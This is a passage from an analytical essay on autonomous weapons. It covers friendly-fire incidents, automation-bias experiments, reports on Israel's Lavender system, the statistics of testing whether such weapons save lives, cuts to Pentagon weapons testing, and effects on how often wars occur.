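More recent shootdowns show that people still make such errors with modern equipment. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea as it returned to its aircraft carrier, and a missile narrowly missed a second jet. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the ship had mistaken the first jet for an incoming missile. Both airmen in the downed jet survived.

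The carrier group had entered the Red Sea only seven days before, so the crew were not tired from a long deployment there. The group had first struck the Houthis hours earlier, and according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the drones and missiles launched in reply arrived sooner than the crew expected. People gave the order to fire. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises a 152-page investigation that found a quick succession of missteps, after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy has a code word, "bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire, but by the time commanders saw the danger it was too late to use it.

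In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy also blamed a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". Forceful backup means subordinates keep speaking up when they think a superior is about to make a mistake. The officer on Vincennes who suggested the aircraft might be a commercial flight spoke up once. Adding people to a decision helps catch more errors only if they are willing to contradict one another.

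The cause is less clear in the worst friendly-fire case of the 2026 war with Iran. On 2 March, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss to Kuwaiti air defences, which could mean a missile battery like Patriot, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed sources who said at least one crewed Kuwaiti fighter was responsible.

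If they are right, a pilot pulled the trigger. Iranian airmen later claimed on state television that their intrusion had confused him (Binnie 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*), but they had an obvious interest in saying so. Without a published finding on who or what misidentified the jets, the case is poor evidence for or against automation.

### Experiments on automation bias

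Accidents can show that people sometimes defer to machines, but not how often. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists have tried to measure it by giving people an aid that is sometimes wrong.

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator, some of them with a computer that warned of problems. Students with the computer missed 41 percent of the problems it failed to report, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same problems. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time. The gauges were always correct and in plain view, so most soldiers would have a harder task.

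A much larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), gave a military task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which the aircraft's features were partly or wholly obscured and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

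In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an algorithm, whether the adviser had finished extensive testing, and whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. This understates the advice's influence, because advice that agreed with their first answer gave them no reason to change it. If right and wrong advice were equally common, about half of it would have contradicted the first answer, so participants would have changed their answer in about 46 percent of disagreements.

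When an algorithm advised them, respondents who knew the least about AI switched their answers in about 20 percent of rounds, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make an army's operators more deferential than no training at all, although the survey compared different people and did not train anyone.

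People deferred to human advisers too. When the adviser had been tested extensively, people switched their answers most often for a human, but when testing was incomplete, they switched more often for the algorithm. Confidence in their own ability also mattered. With an algorithm advising, people who got every practice round right switched in 18 percent of rounds, compared with more than 25 percent for people who got none right.

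These figures don't show how often soldiers would catch a machine's mistakes. The main measure counts every switch, including sensible switches to correct advice. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the 5 practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to doubt themselves. They were also members of the public with no lives at stake. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for the junior personnel who do such work, but trained operators should do better than chance.

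A smaller result concerns people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. Among those who had done badly in practice and had little background in AI, only about half of these switches were to the right answer. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 percent were. Knowledge seemed to help people tell good advice from bad, which a useful human check requires, rather than simply making them more suspicious.

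### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Reports about Israel's war in Gaza describe humans doing little to check a machine's output. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to armed groups and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000. They said the army began relying on Lavender widely after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding it about 90 percent accurate.

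One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. That check would catch a woman wrongly marked as a fighter but no wrongly marked men, so $c$ would be zero for those men. If 10 of every 100 names were wrong and all 10 were men, the check would leave all 10 on the list.

The Israeli army denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal definition. The two accounts may differ partly because practice differed from written procedure, but outsiders cannot settle the matter without the army's records of how long people spent reviewing targets and how often they rejected them.

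Even in the officers' account, people approved Lavender's targets and other people dropped the bombs, so it is not an autonomous weapon. It is relevant because a machine's output can determine who dies even when a human trigger exists on paper. Schneider, introducing his interview with Horowitz, says the real danger is less killer drones than generals who trust their dashboards too much. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would not cover a system like Lavender.

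### Repair the check or stop relying on it

People draw two conclusions from this evidence. One is that armies should improve the human check, and some of the repairs are modest. After the loss of Flight 655, the US Department of Defense inquiry recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the transponder equipment follow the selected aircraft automatically. It also suggested flying some target drones like airliners during live missile exercises, which would let an army measure $c$ directly by counting how often crews held their fire.

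Operators would also need a source of information separate from the machine's, enough time to consult it, and commanders who do not punish them for refusing to fire. These measures cost money and mean that operators will pass up some valid shots. Patriot's training record suggests that an army can know about a weakness for ten years without fixing it.

The other conclusion is that governments should stop presenting an ineffective check as protection. A supporter of autonomy may argue from this that a person who approves everything only adds delay, so the army should remove that person and judge the machine by its own error rate. An opponent may instead argue that if the machine's error rate is unacceptable without a check, the army should not use the machine with a check that fails. Both treat $c$ as zero until somebody has measured it, which is a sensible rule for any army that offers its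 human trigger as a reason for trust.

Improving human review makes most sense when people have minutes or hours to decide, as they usually do when choosing a person or building to attack. If they have only seconds, even a good operator may add little, so protection has to come earlier, from tighter target criteria and from keeping the automatic mode off when many friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby.

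## Whether the claim of saved lives can be tested

An army needs to know how often the machine is wrong, whether it repairs its human checks or drops them. To test the claim that autonomous weapons save lives, it also needs to know whether people fighting the same engagements would have killed more of those they should have spared. Even Arkin wants armies to wait until the machines have demonstrated this benefit, so the argument's defenders need a test too.

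### What a fair test needs

To test whether autonomous weapons save lives, an army might compare drones that pick their own targets with drones that fire only when an operator approves the shot. A fair comparison would need an agreed measure of harm, a human baseline, matched conditions, enough independent cases, and someone who can establish which of the dead were civilians.

The obvious measure, wrongful shots per engagement, misses the extra deaths when a weapon fires more often. Counting deaths per month of fighting would include them, but the army would then have to decide which months had the same amount of fighting. If the new weapon saves soldiers but kills more civilians, the army also has to decide how to weigh those lives against each other.

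The choice of baseline can determine the result in advance. Horowitz told Schneider that he would consider autonomous weapons ready when they perform at least as well as the weapons armies already have. An autonomous weapon can easily meet that standard when compared with an artillery shell, which cannot distinguish a barracks from a school, but the same weapon may fail when compared with a drone that has a good camera and a patient operator.

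In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) questions whether any human average is the right standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters can't excuse himself by saying that other soldiers kill three. Soldiers could always refrain from such attacks, so Sparrow suggests that the proper standard might be perfection. On that view, a machine could do better than the human average and still be unfit for use.

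Conditions have to match because the setting can affect the results more than the shooter does, as the example of one classifier in two districts showed. If commanders send autonomous drones to an empty front and leave the villages to operators, the autonomous drones will probably have the better record even if their software is worse. Medical researchers avoid this problem by assigning patients to treatments at random. An army could randomly assign missions to autonomous or human-operated drones, but its commanders would then have to stop choosing the weapon that suits each mission during a war.

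Poor records can even reverse the result. Suppose operators kill wrongly in 5 percent of engagements and the autonomous drone in 8 percent. Investigators discover 60 percent of the operators' mistakes, because somebody was watching, but only 30 percent of the drone's, because it flew beyond radio range. The records will show wrongful killings in 3 percent of the operators' engagements and 2.4 percent of the drone's, so the drone will look safer even though it kills wrongly more often.

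### How many engagements it takes

The simplest statistical question is how much a clean record proves. If a weapon's true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Testers can rule out any $p$ that would have made such a clean run less than 5 percent likely. The highest error rate they cannot rule out therefore satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

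because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the error rate could still be as high as 1 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,700 if the weapon makes a single mistake along the way.

Comparing a machine with people takes a different calculation. If $p_1$ is the human error rate and $p_2$ the machine's, each group needs roughly

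$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

engagements. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance, which statisticians call its power, of detecting a real difference of the stated size.

| Human error rate | Machine error rate | Engagements needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
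| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 5% | 2.5% | about 900 |
| 5% | 4% | about 6,700 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 |

Investigators would have a lot of work to do if they had to visit the sites of nine hundred engagements and find out who died, even though that is a small number in a war where drones attack every day. The result would also rest on only about 45 wrongful attacks by people and 23 by machines, so a few mistakes about who was a civilian could change it. The table also shows that the claim is harder to test for careful armies, because when both error rates are low, it takes far more engagements to show that one is half the other.

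### When every weapon runs the same software

Both calculations assume that the trials are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in the next more likely. If a thousand drones run the same program, and it misclassifies a spade as a rifle when low sun lights it from the side, every drone that encounters a farmer with a spade at dusk may make the same error. Soldiers' errors also cluster, because soldiers share training, orders and rumours, but a whole army is less likely to misidentify the same object in the same light.

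Statisticians can correct for clustering if they know how strong it is. When engagements come in batches of $m$ and the errors within a batch have a correlation of $r$, the number of independent engagements they are worth is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}.$$

If 900 engagements come from 30 operations with 30 engagements each, and the correlation $r$ between outcomes in the same operation is 0.2, they provide only about as much information as 130 independent engagements. With operations of the same size, the army would need about 6,100 engagements to get the information it expected from 900.

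Testers can draw their scenes only from past wars, test ranges and their own imagination, not at random from the war to come, so a situation may turn up less often in the test than on the battlefield. This makes a flaw in shared software harder to detect. If the software misidentifies a spade at dusk and no test scene includes one, 30,000 clean trials will reveal no more about this flaw than 3,000 would.

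One advantage of identical copies is that engineers who find a flaw can correct it in every weapon at once. But the corrected program is, strictly speaking, a new program, so its count of trials without a failure starts again from zero. Engineers may have good reason to think a small change affected nothing else, but they would have to check.

### Untested, untestable or undefined

Critics say that the life-saving claim is untested, that nobody could test it acceptably, or that the comparison it rests on has no stable meaning. People often conflate these objections, but answering one may not answer the others.

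The most modest objection is that the claim is untested. In 2013 more than 270 engineers and scientists called for a ban, partly because they saw no clear scientific evidence that robots could identify targets accurately or judge proportionality. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose founders included Noel Sharkey, Peter Asaro and Sparrow, organised the call. Some opponents of a ban largely agree about the evidence. Zając (2024), a philosopher who thinks a universal ban is unjustified, writes in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* that his own side has yet to develop tests that could settle whether a given design obeys the law, especially in harder environments.

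One objection is that nobody could test the claim acceptably. In the most direct test, an army would send an unproven weapon among real people and count those it killed by mistake. The people at risk would not have agreed to take part and often could not leave. Sparrow holds that when nobody can reasonably expect a machine to respect civilians, sending it into combat is defensible only if the number of deaths is all that matters. That view would rule out using the battlefield to find out whether a machine respects civilians.

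Some supporters reply that civilians might consent, because robots would endanger them less than soldiers would. Sparrow discusses a version of this argument based on reports that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army. He answers that such consent is close to coerced, because the attackers have offered people a choice between two threats they did nothing to deserve. The preference is still evidence about which threat people fear more, but it does not mean they have volunteered for an experiment.

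This is a strong objection to using combat as a weapon's first test. But armies also introduce new bombs and missiles without controlled trials on civilians, so the lack of such a trial doesn't distinguish autonomous weapons from other weapons. Without one, claims about lives saved will have to rest on weaker evidence.

The objection that the comparison is ill-defined would apply even if testing were harmless, because enemies adapt, software changes and wars do not repeat. An error rate measured in spring against fighters in uniform may be wrong by autumn if the fighters have changed clothes and engineers have retrained the software. The 2013 call warned that nobody can predict how opposing armies' programs will interact when each army keeps its program secret. In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict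 and explain.

The human baseline shifts too, since soldiers learn, tire and change units. Armies still learn useful things about armour, medicine and tactics from past wars. The sensible response is to limit the claim to one version of the software, one kind of target and one set of conditions, and to treat it as temporary. It will hold longer for a naval gun that shoots down missiles, which have to fly fast towards the ship to hit it, than for a drone looking for fighters, who can change their clothes.

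### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless cars show what evidence for such a claim can look like. The largest body of data comes from Waymo, an American company that runs driverless taxis. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Over that distance, they had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95 percent fewer than the roughly 58 human drivers would have had. They had about 183 crashes causing any injury, 82 percent fewer than the roughly 1,024 human drivers would have had.

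Waymo built its human baseline from police records in the places where its taxis operate. It left out motorways and gave more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also raised the human injury-crash rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. This correction is uncertain, but without it Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be about 74 percent lower than the human rate.

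These are the company's own figures, though it publishes the data behind them and outsiders have found large reductions too. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American institute that insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human-driven miles and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million miles in which insurance claims for bodily injury were 92 percent lower than for drivers in general, and 90 percent lower than for people driving the newest cars.

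In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) argued in January that the question was open and that there were better ways to prevent crashes anyway. Waymo's mileage has grown considerably since then, and its lower injury rate is now hard to attribute to chance. Death rates are harder to compare because deaths are so rare. CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) judged 96 million miles far too few. Even if a fleet drove 271 million miles without a fatal crash, the rule of three would rule out only fatal crash rates above about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the death rate on American roads.

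One system's safety record is also weak evidence of another's safety. In San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that driverless cars from Cruise, a competitor, crashed at a higher rate than Waymo's. A system's record also may not hold in new places. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' warning that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. In the IIHS study, the reduction in all crashes ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco, while the small sample in Austin showed a slight increase.

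War lacks most of the conditions that made this comparison possible.

| What the comparison needs | Driverless taxis | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| A measure of use | Miles driven | No agreed unit, since the number of engagements depends on who decides to shoot |
| Reports of harm | The regulator requires a report of every crash with an alleged injury | Armies mostly investigate their own attacks |
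| A human baseline | Police records covering billions of miles | Few records of the times soldiers correctly held fire |
| Matched conditions | The same cities, weighted by district | Commanders choose where to use each weapon |
| Agreement on who counts as a victim | Anyone the crash injures | Often disputed, because it depends on what the person was doing |
| Stable surroundings | Other drivers want to avoid a crash | The enemy wants the weapon to make mistakes |

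The worst gap may be the lack of data on how much these weapons are used. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) studies driverless car crashes without mileage data, so it can show which types of crash make up a larger share for driverless cars than for human drivers, but not which group crashes more often. Lewis's figure for misidentification in Afghanistan has the same limit.

### Tests that need not kill anyone

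Supporters of autonomous weapons can answer that the weapons can be tested outside combat. Navies can fire at target missiles and drones over an empty sea, where the testers know what every target is. These range tests give good evidence about a gun like Phalanx, but they are too expensive to run thousands of times. After 20 interceptions without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent. The tests also have to include things the weapon should not shoot, because a gun that fired at everything would get a perfect score if missiles were the only targets.

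Zając extends this approach to uncrewed fighter jets in airspace closed to civilian traffic. Every aircraft there is military, and the crew of a modern fighter has no practical way to surrender except by bailing out. He therefore sees no reason to expect such a weapon to break the laws of war inside the zone. Testers would mainly have to show that it stays there and can tell its own side from the enemy. The Patriot shootdowns suggest that telling friend from enemy is hard, and an airliner could still stray into a closed zone, but engineers could measure both problems on a test range.

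Sparrow accepts a good deal of this. He thinks machines might even be more reliable than people against aircraft, warships, tanks and mobile artillery in a limited area. His main reservation concerns enemies who can no longer fight. A ship that has lost its guns, or whose whole crew is struggling to keep it afloat, may look the same on radar as a ship ready for battle, so a fair range test would have to include disabled targets.

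For targets among civilians, an army could run the software alongside human crews without giving it control of the weapon. The software would receive the same video as the operator and record when it would have fired. The person and the machine would be tested on the same scene at the same moment, which solves the problem of matched conditions. This test can also need fewer scenes, because only those where one is right and the other wrong help show which makes fewer errors. Suppose only the person is wrong in 3 percent of scenes, only the machine in 0.5 percent, and both in 2 percent. Their error rates are then 5 and 2.5 percent, as in the earlier example, but about 440 scenes would be enough to detect the difference.

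Silent running has a precedent in tests of self-driving cars. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with trained operators ready to take over, and includes both real and simulated collisions. It explains that minor events happen more often than severe ones, so testers need fewer miles to measure them. An army could likewise count how often the software locks on to a civilian. These errors would happen more often than deaths, and would hurt nobody while the weapon is off.

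The method has limits. Someone still has to find out who the people in the video were, including those only the software would have fired at. The enemy is reacting to the human crew, so the test won't show how fighters would try to fool the software. It also can't measure the benefit of a robot moving closer for a better look, because the software has only the crew's video to work from. Even so, of the methods that put nobody at extra risk, this one probably comes closest to the comparison needed to test the argument.

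Engineers could test the claim more cheaply by replaying past incidents, running a program on the data tapes from the Vincennes or the drone video from Uruzgan and checking whether it would have held fire. But these incidents were archived because people got them wrong. In 100 scenes chosen for that reason, the human error rate is 100 percent, and a program that guessed at random would look like a great improvement. A fair test also needs ordinary scenes, such as soldiers correctly leaving a farmer alone, but armies have less reason to keep those records. Engineers may also have trained the software on the famous cases, so its success on them might not show that it can judge new ones.

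Simulation can supply any number of trials, but 3,000 runs without an error put an upper limit on the error rate only for the simulated world. The simulation won't include situations its programmers didn't think of, such as children dragging metal pipes. Simulation is therefore better at finding faults than at showing that none remain. An army could use it to reject a weapon before a range test, but should not accept a weapon because it passed in simulation.

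Some experiments have compared software with people directly. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series called DASH, in which software and human teams worked out responses to the same simulated battle problems. The Air Force reported that the software was much faster and that the best software produced workable plans more often than the human teams did. Choosing a workable plan is a different skill from telling civilians from fighters, so the result is little evidence about civilian deaths.

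*Jason Matheny* (2024) is a weak source, a blog post quoting the head of the research organisation RAND, but it addresses the question more directly. Matheny calls the empirical work on error rates "mixed" and says some analyses found that autonomous weapons probably had lower miss rates and probably caused fewer civilian casualties. A lower miss rate would not by itself mean fewer civilian deaths.

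### Who has to prove what

A different reply is that it seems unfair to demand proof only from those who say the weapons save lives, since nobody has shown that soldiers identify people better than software does. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that nearly every critique of these weapons rests on the idea that they are unacceptable because they are not human. One claim he disputes is that machines will never be able to obey the laws of war because they lack human understanding and compassion.

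The reply succeeds against critics who claim to know the answer. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic concluded in their 2012 report, *Losing Humanity*, that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to comply with the laws of war. A campaign page, *Myths vs. Fact*, lists as a myth the claim that such weapons will lead to fewer civilian casualties. Both go too far, because the claim that these weapons save lives is untested and may be true.

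Soldiers and autonomous weapons carry different risks, even if equally little is known about how well each performs. Armies have seen how soldiers fail in many wars and under many commanders, even if they have measured it badly. New software might do much better or much worse than soldiers, and every copy would share any serious flaw. That is a reason to begin with few weapons and easy targets, so that mistakes would show up before the software was widely used.

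Zając divides the burden of proof between the two sides. He argues that anyone who wants to use a particular autonomous weapon must prove that it can obey the laws of war, in tests that realistically reproduce its intended use. He suspects that many designs based on machine learning will fail, perhaps all of them for a time, and he expects manufacturers and armed forces to press for easier tests. But opponents who say that no such weapon could ever obey the law are, he says, making a universal claim, which a single plausible counterexample refutes, and he thinks his example of fighter jets in closed airspace is one.

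For other objections, such as the danger that the weapons will spread to terrorists, he puts the burden on those who want a ban. Governments have a duty to protect their citizens, and he argues that asking Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea to give up a powerful weapon means asking them to accept a serious risk. This argument depends on the weapons giving a large military advantage, which he assumes for the sake of the article, though he admits their value is still somewhat speculative.

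Under his division, passing the tests would show that a weapon can be used lawfully, but not that it kills fewer civilians than soldiers would. An army could reasonably adopt such a weapon for its military value without making any humanitarian claim. Officials who also say that it saves lives would ordinarily be expected to support that claim.

### What the Pentagon tests

Conroy (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, told a Red Cross conference that autonomous weapons could become better than people at complying with the law. She was speaking as a panellist, not for the Red Cross. She worried that governments would not pay for what this requires, including tests and scenarios that cover the legally relevant facts before a weapon is used in war. She also noted that people had carefully planned some of the worst harm to civilians in current conflicts, using software that did exactly what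 they asked. The machine's measured error rate would not include those deaths.

The United States has an unusually formal system for testing weapons. Manufacturers and programme offices first check whether a weapon meets its specifications. Ordinary crews then use major systems in realistic conditions during operational tests, while live-fire tests assess how well a system survives attack and how much damage it does. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, oversees this work and reports to Congress on shortfalls in effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality. None of these criteria compares the rate of wrongful deaths with a human baseline, so even a fully staffed office would not automatically produce the evidence needed to support the claim that these weapons save lives.

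In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. According to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025), he said an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions, and that the change would save $300 million a year. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that he also ended contractor support within seven days. The reorganisation abolished two directorates, one for space and missile defence and one for emerging technologies. These fields are among the closest to autonomous weapons. A new space unit has since taken on some of the directorates' work.

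*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, examines the effects. The testing office's authorised posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026. The office oversaw 173 programmes in 2025, down from 265 in 2024, partly for ordinary reasons such as finished tests and cancelled weapons. The remaining staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to assess, sometimes in fields they did not know. They also feared that the armed services could use a fast-track route for new weapons to avoid operational tests. Military Times reports that the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts on that route in February 2026.

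The auditors found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but they did not confirm a case. Their audit also covers weapons in general, so it doesn't show that any autonomous weapon missed a test. But software that changes every few weeks needs more testing than a gun that stays the same for years, and the office now has fewer people to oversee that testing. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a similar shortage in the separate office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI, which had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

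Outsiders can also check less now. On 30 July 2026 the testing office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reports the Pentagon's explanation that enemies could use AI to combine scattered details into a picture of American weaknesses. The concern is plausible because the reports describe weaknesses, but they also let the public read about problems such as the poor training of Patriot crews. Readers now need a military access card, which the Pentagon issues only after an FBI background check.

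## Effects on the number and course of wars

Even a fair test of an autonomous weapon would measure only how often it kills wrongly when it fires. The death toll also depends on how often armies fire it and how many wars they fight. If the weapon halves wrongful deaths per engagement but armies fight three times as many engagements, total wrongful deaths rise by half.

Splitting the number of engagements in two makes the dispute clearer. With $W$ for the number of wars, $E$ for the engagements in each and $h$ for the wrongful deaths per engagement, total wrongful deaths are

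$$D = W \times E \times h.$$

If $h$ halves while wars become 20 percent more common and each involves 50 percent more engagements, the total still falls by 10 percent. Critics therefore need to show a large increase in fighting, and the more accurate the weapon, the larger the increase must be.

The formula also understates the harm of an extra war, because $D$ leaves out the deaths of soldiers and bystanders whose killing may be lawful. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) base their case on this wider harm in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons cause no more civilian casualties than conventional war, and still expect them to lead to more wars. They support this with reasoning and historical parallels rather than their own data.

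### The political cost of starting a war

Voters tend to turn against wars in which their own soldiers die. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that a government able to attack without risking its troops would face less scrutiny at home. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that a weaker country, unable to kill the attacker's soldiers, might resort to terrorism to inflict losses.

Remotely piloted drones offer a way to test the first step. Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, gave more than 3,000 Americans invented news stories about a planned attack in Yemen. The 12 versions varied the means of attack (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and its aim (fighting terrorists, stopping mass killings, punishing a threat to oil shipments or propping up a government). Roughly 300 people read each version.

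Respondents supported drone strikes more than ground attacks whatever the aim, but the difference was small, about the size of the usual gap between men's and women's support. The average answer for every version fell between "somewhat disapprove" and "somewhat approve". When the aim was to stop mass killings, respondents preferred piloted aircraft to drones.

The small effect may come from what readers infer about the conflict rather than from the soldiers' safety. When they learn that the government has chosen drones, they may assume, for instance, that the conflict would be especially dangerous for troops. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, ran three more experiments in which the weather dictated the choice of weapon, and support for drones and for ground troops did not differ.

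These experiments are fairly good evidence against a large shift in American public opinion, but governments can start or join wars without asking the public. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025), in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse*, point out that China was reluctant to send troops into Myanmar's civil war yet supplied the ruling junta with drones. In Sudan, foreign governments have supplied drones to both sides. These cases fit the argument that drones make intervention politically easier, though some of these governments might have sent other weapons if they had no drones.

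Letting a drone fire without a human trigger adds little to this effect if its pilot is already thousands of kilometres from the fighting, as Walsh and Schulzke note. It matters more for pilots near the front, because the enemy hunts them. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* describes a Russian drone project that included software for locating enemy operators through their control links. An army that no longer needed operators near the front could attack at less risk to its own people.

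### Crises that stop short of war

Using uncrewed machines may also make a confrontation less likely to escalate. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether losing a crew along with an aircraft changed the response to a shootdown. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. For four teams the aircraft was a drone, and for the other three it was a similar aircraft lost with its crew of four.

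The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force, but none recommended military strikes. All three teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes regardless of whether a crew had died, the chance that they would be the same three that had lost a crew is 1 in 35.

Lin-Greenberg also found support in a survey experiment with military officers. But the players were responding to the loss of one unarmed, remotely piloted drone. If an autonomous drone killed a country's soldiers, their government would have deaths to avenge, and it might be even angrier if nobody could explain why the drone had attacked. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if a country keeps losing drones.

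His argument allows that machines may make confrontations more frequent as well as calmer. In an invented example, 10 crises, each with a 20 percent chance of escalating to war, produce 2 wars on average. If machines triple the number of crises, the average falls to 1.5 wars if they also cut the chance of escalation to 5 percent, but rises to 3 if they cut it only to 10 percent.

### More shots for each decision

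Autonomy raises the number of targets an operator can attack in a day, because the operator no longer has to guide every drone. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut, Ukraine, in 2024 and killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that artificial intelligence identified the targets and that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. If his account is right, software made every decision after people launched the swarm.

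The number of engagements would not necessarily rise tenfold, because an army also needs enough drones and targets. The 2026 war with Iran suggests that both limits can be high. Fair Observer's *The Future of AI-Enabled Drone Warfare After the US–Iran Conflict* cites reports that American forces, using software to help select targets, hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days. It puts the price of a new American attack drone at about $35,000, against more than $2.5 million for a Tomahawk cruise missile. The software did not fire weapons automatically, and the totals don't show how many strikes the same forces would have carried out without it.

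The number of attacks and the deaths per attack can rise together, as they did in Sudan in 2025. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) reports figures from ACLED, which records political violence. Drone attacks rose by 81 percent that year and deaths from them by 600 percent, to at least 2,670, so deaths per attack nearly quadrupled. The dead include fighters, so the figures do not measure wrongful killing, and they cover all drones, most of which people presumably steered.

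### Arms racing and automatic replies

An army that has a person check each shot may lose to one that doesn't, so each side has a reason to remove its checks even if both would prefer that both kept them. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) raises this worry about the war in Ukraine, where both armies have been adding autonomy. But jamming gives each army a reason to add autonomy whatever the other does, so the fact that both have done so is weak evidence that one side's choice caused the other's.

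*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) doubts that "arms race" is the right label for what may be ordinary modernisation, and leaves open whether an arms race would end in war or stable deterrence. Restraint by one side may also be worthwhile. Breaking Defense reports on a tabletop game run by two American research organisations, in which experts concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for uncrewed aircraft and ships even if China refused or cheated. But those rules were for avoiding collisions, which would put an army at much less of a disadvantage than slower shooting would.

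Once both sides have autonomous weapons, the weapons may react to each other. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gives the example of border patrol systems that accidentally start firing on one another. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions the fear of "flash wars", which would escalate too quickly for people to intervene.

Whether such an exchange dies out depends on how strongly each system replies. Let $r$ be the average number of shots one side's system fires in answer to each shot by the other. The total after $n$ rounds of replies is

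$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^n.$$

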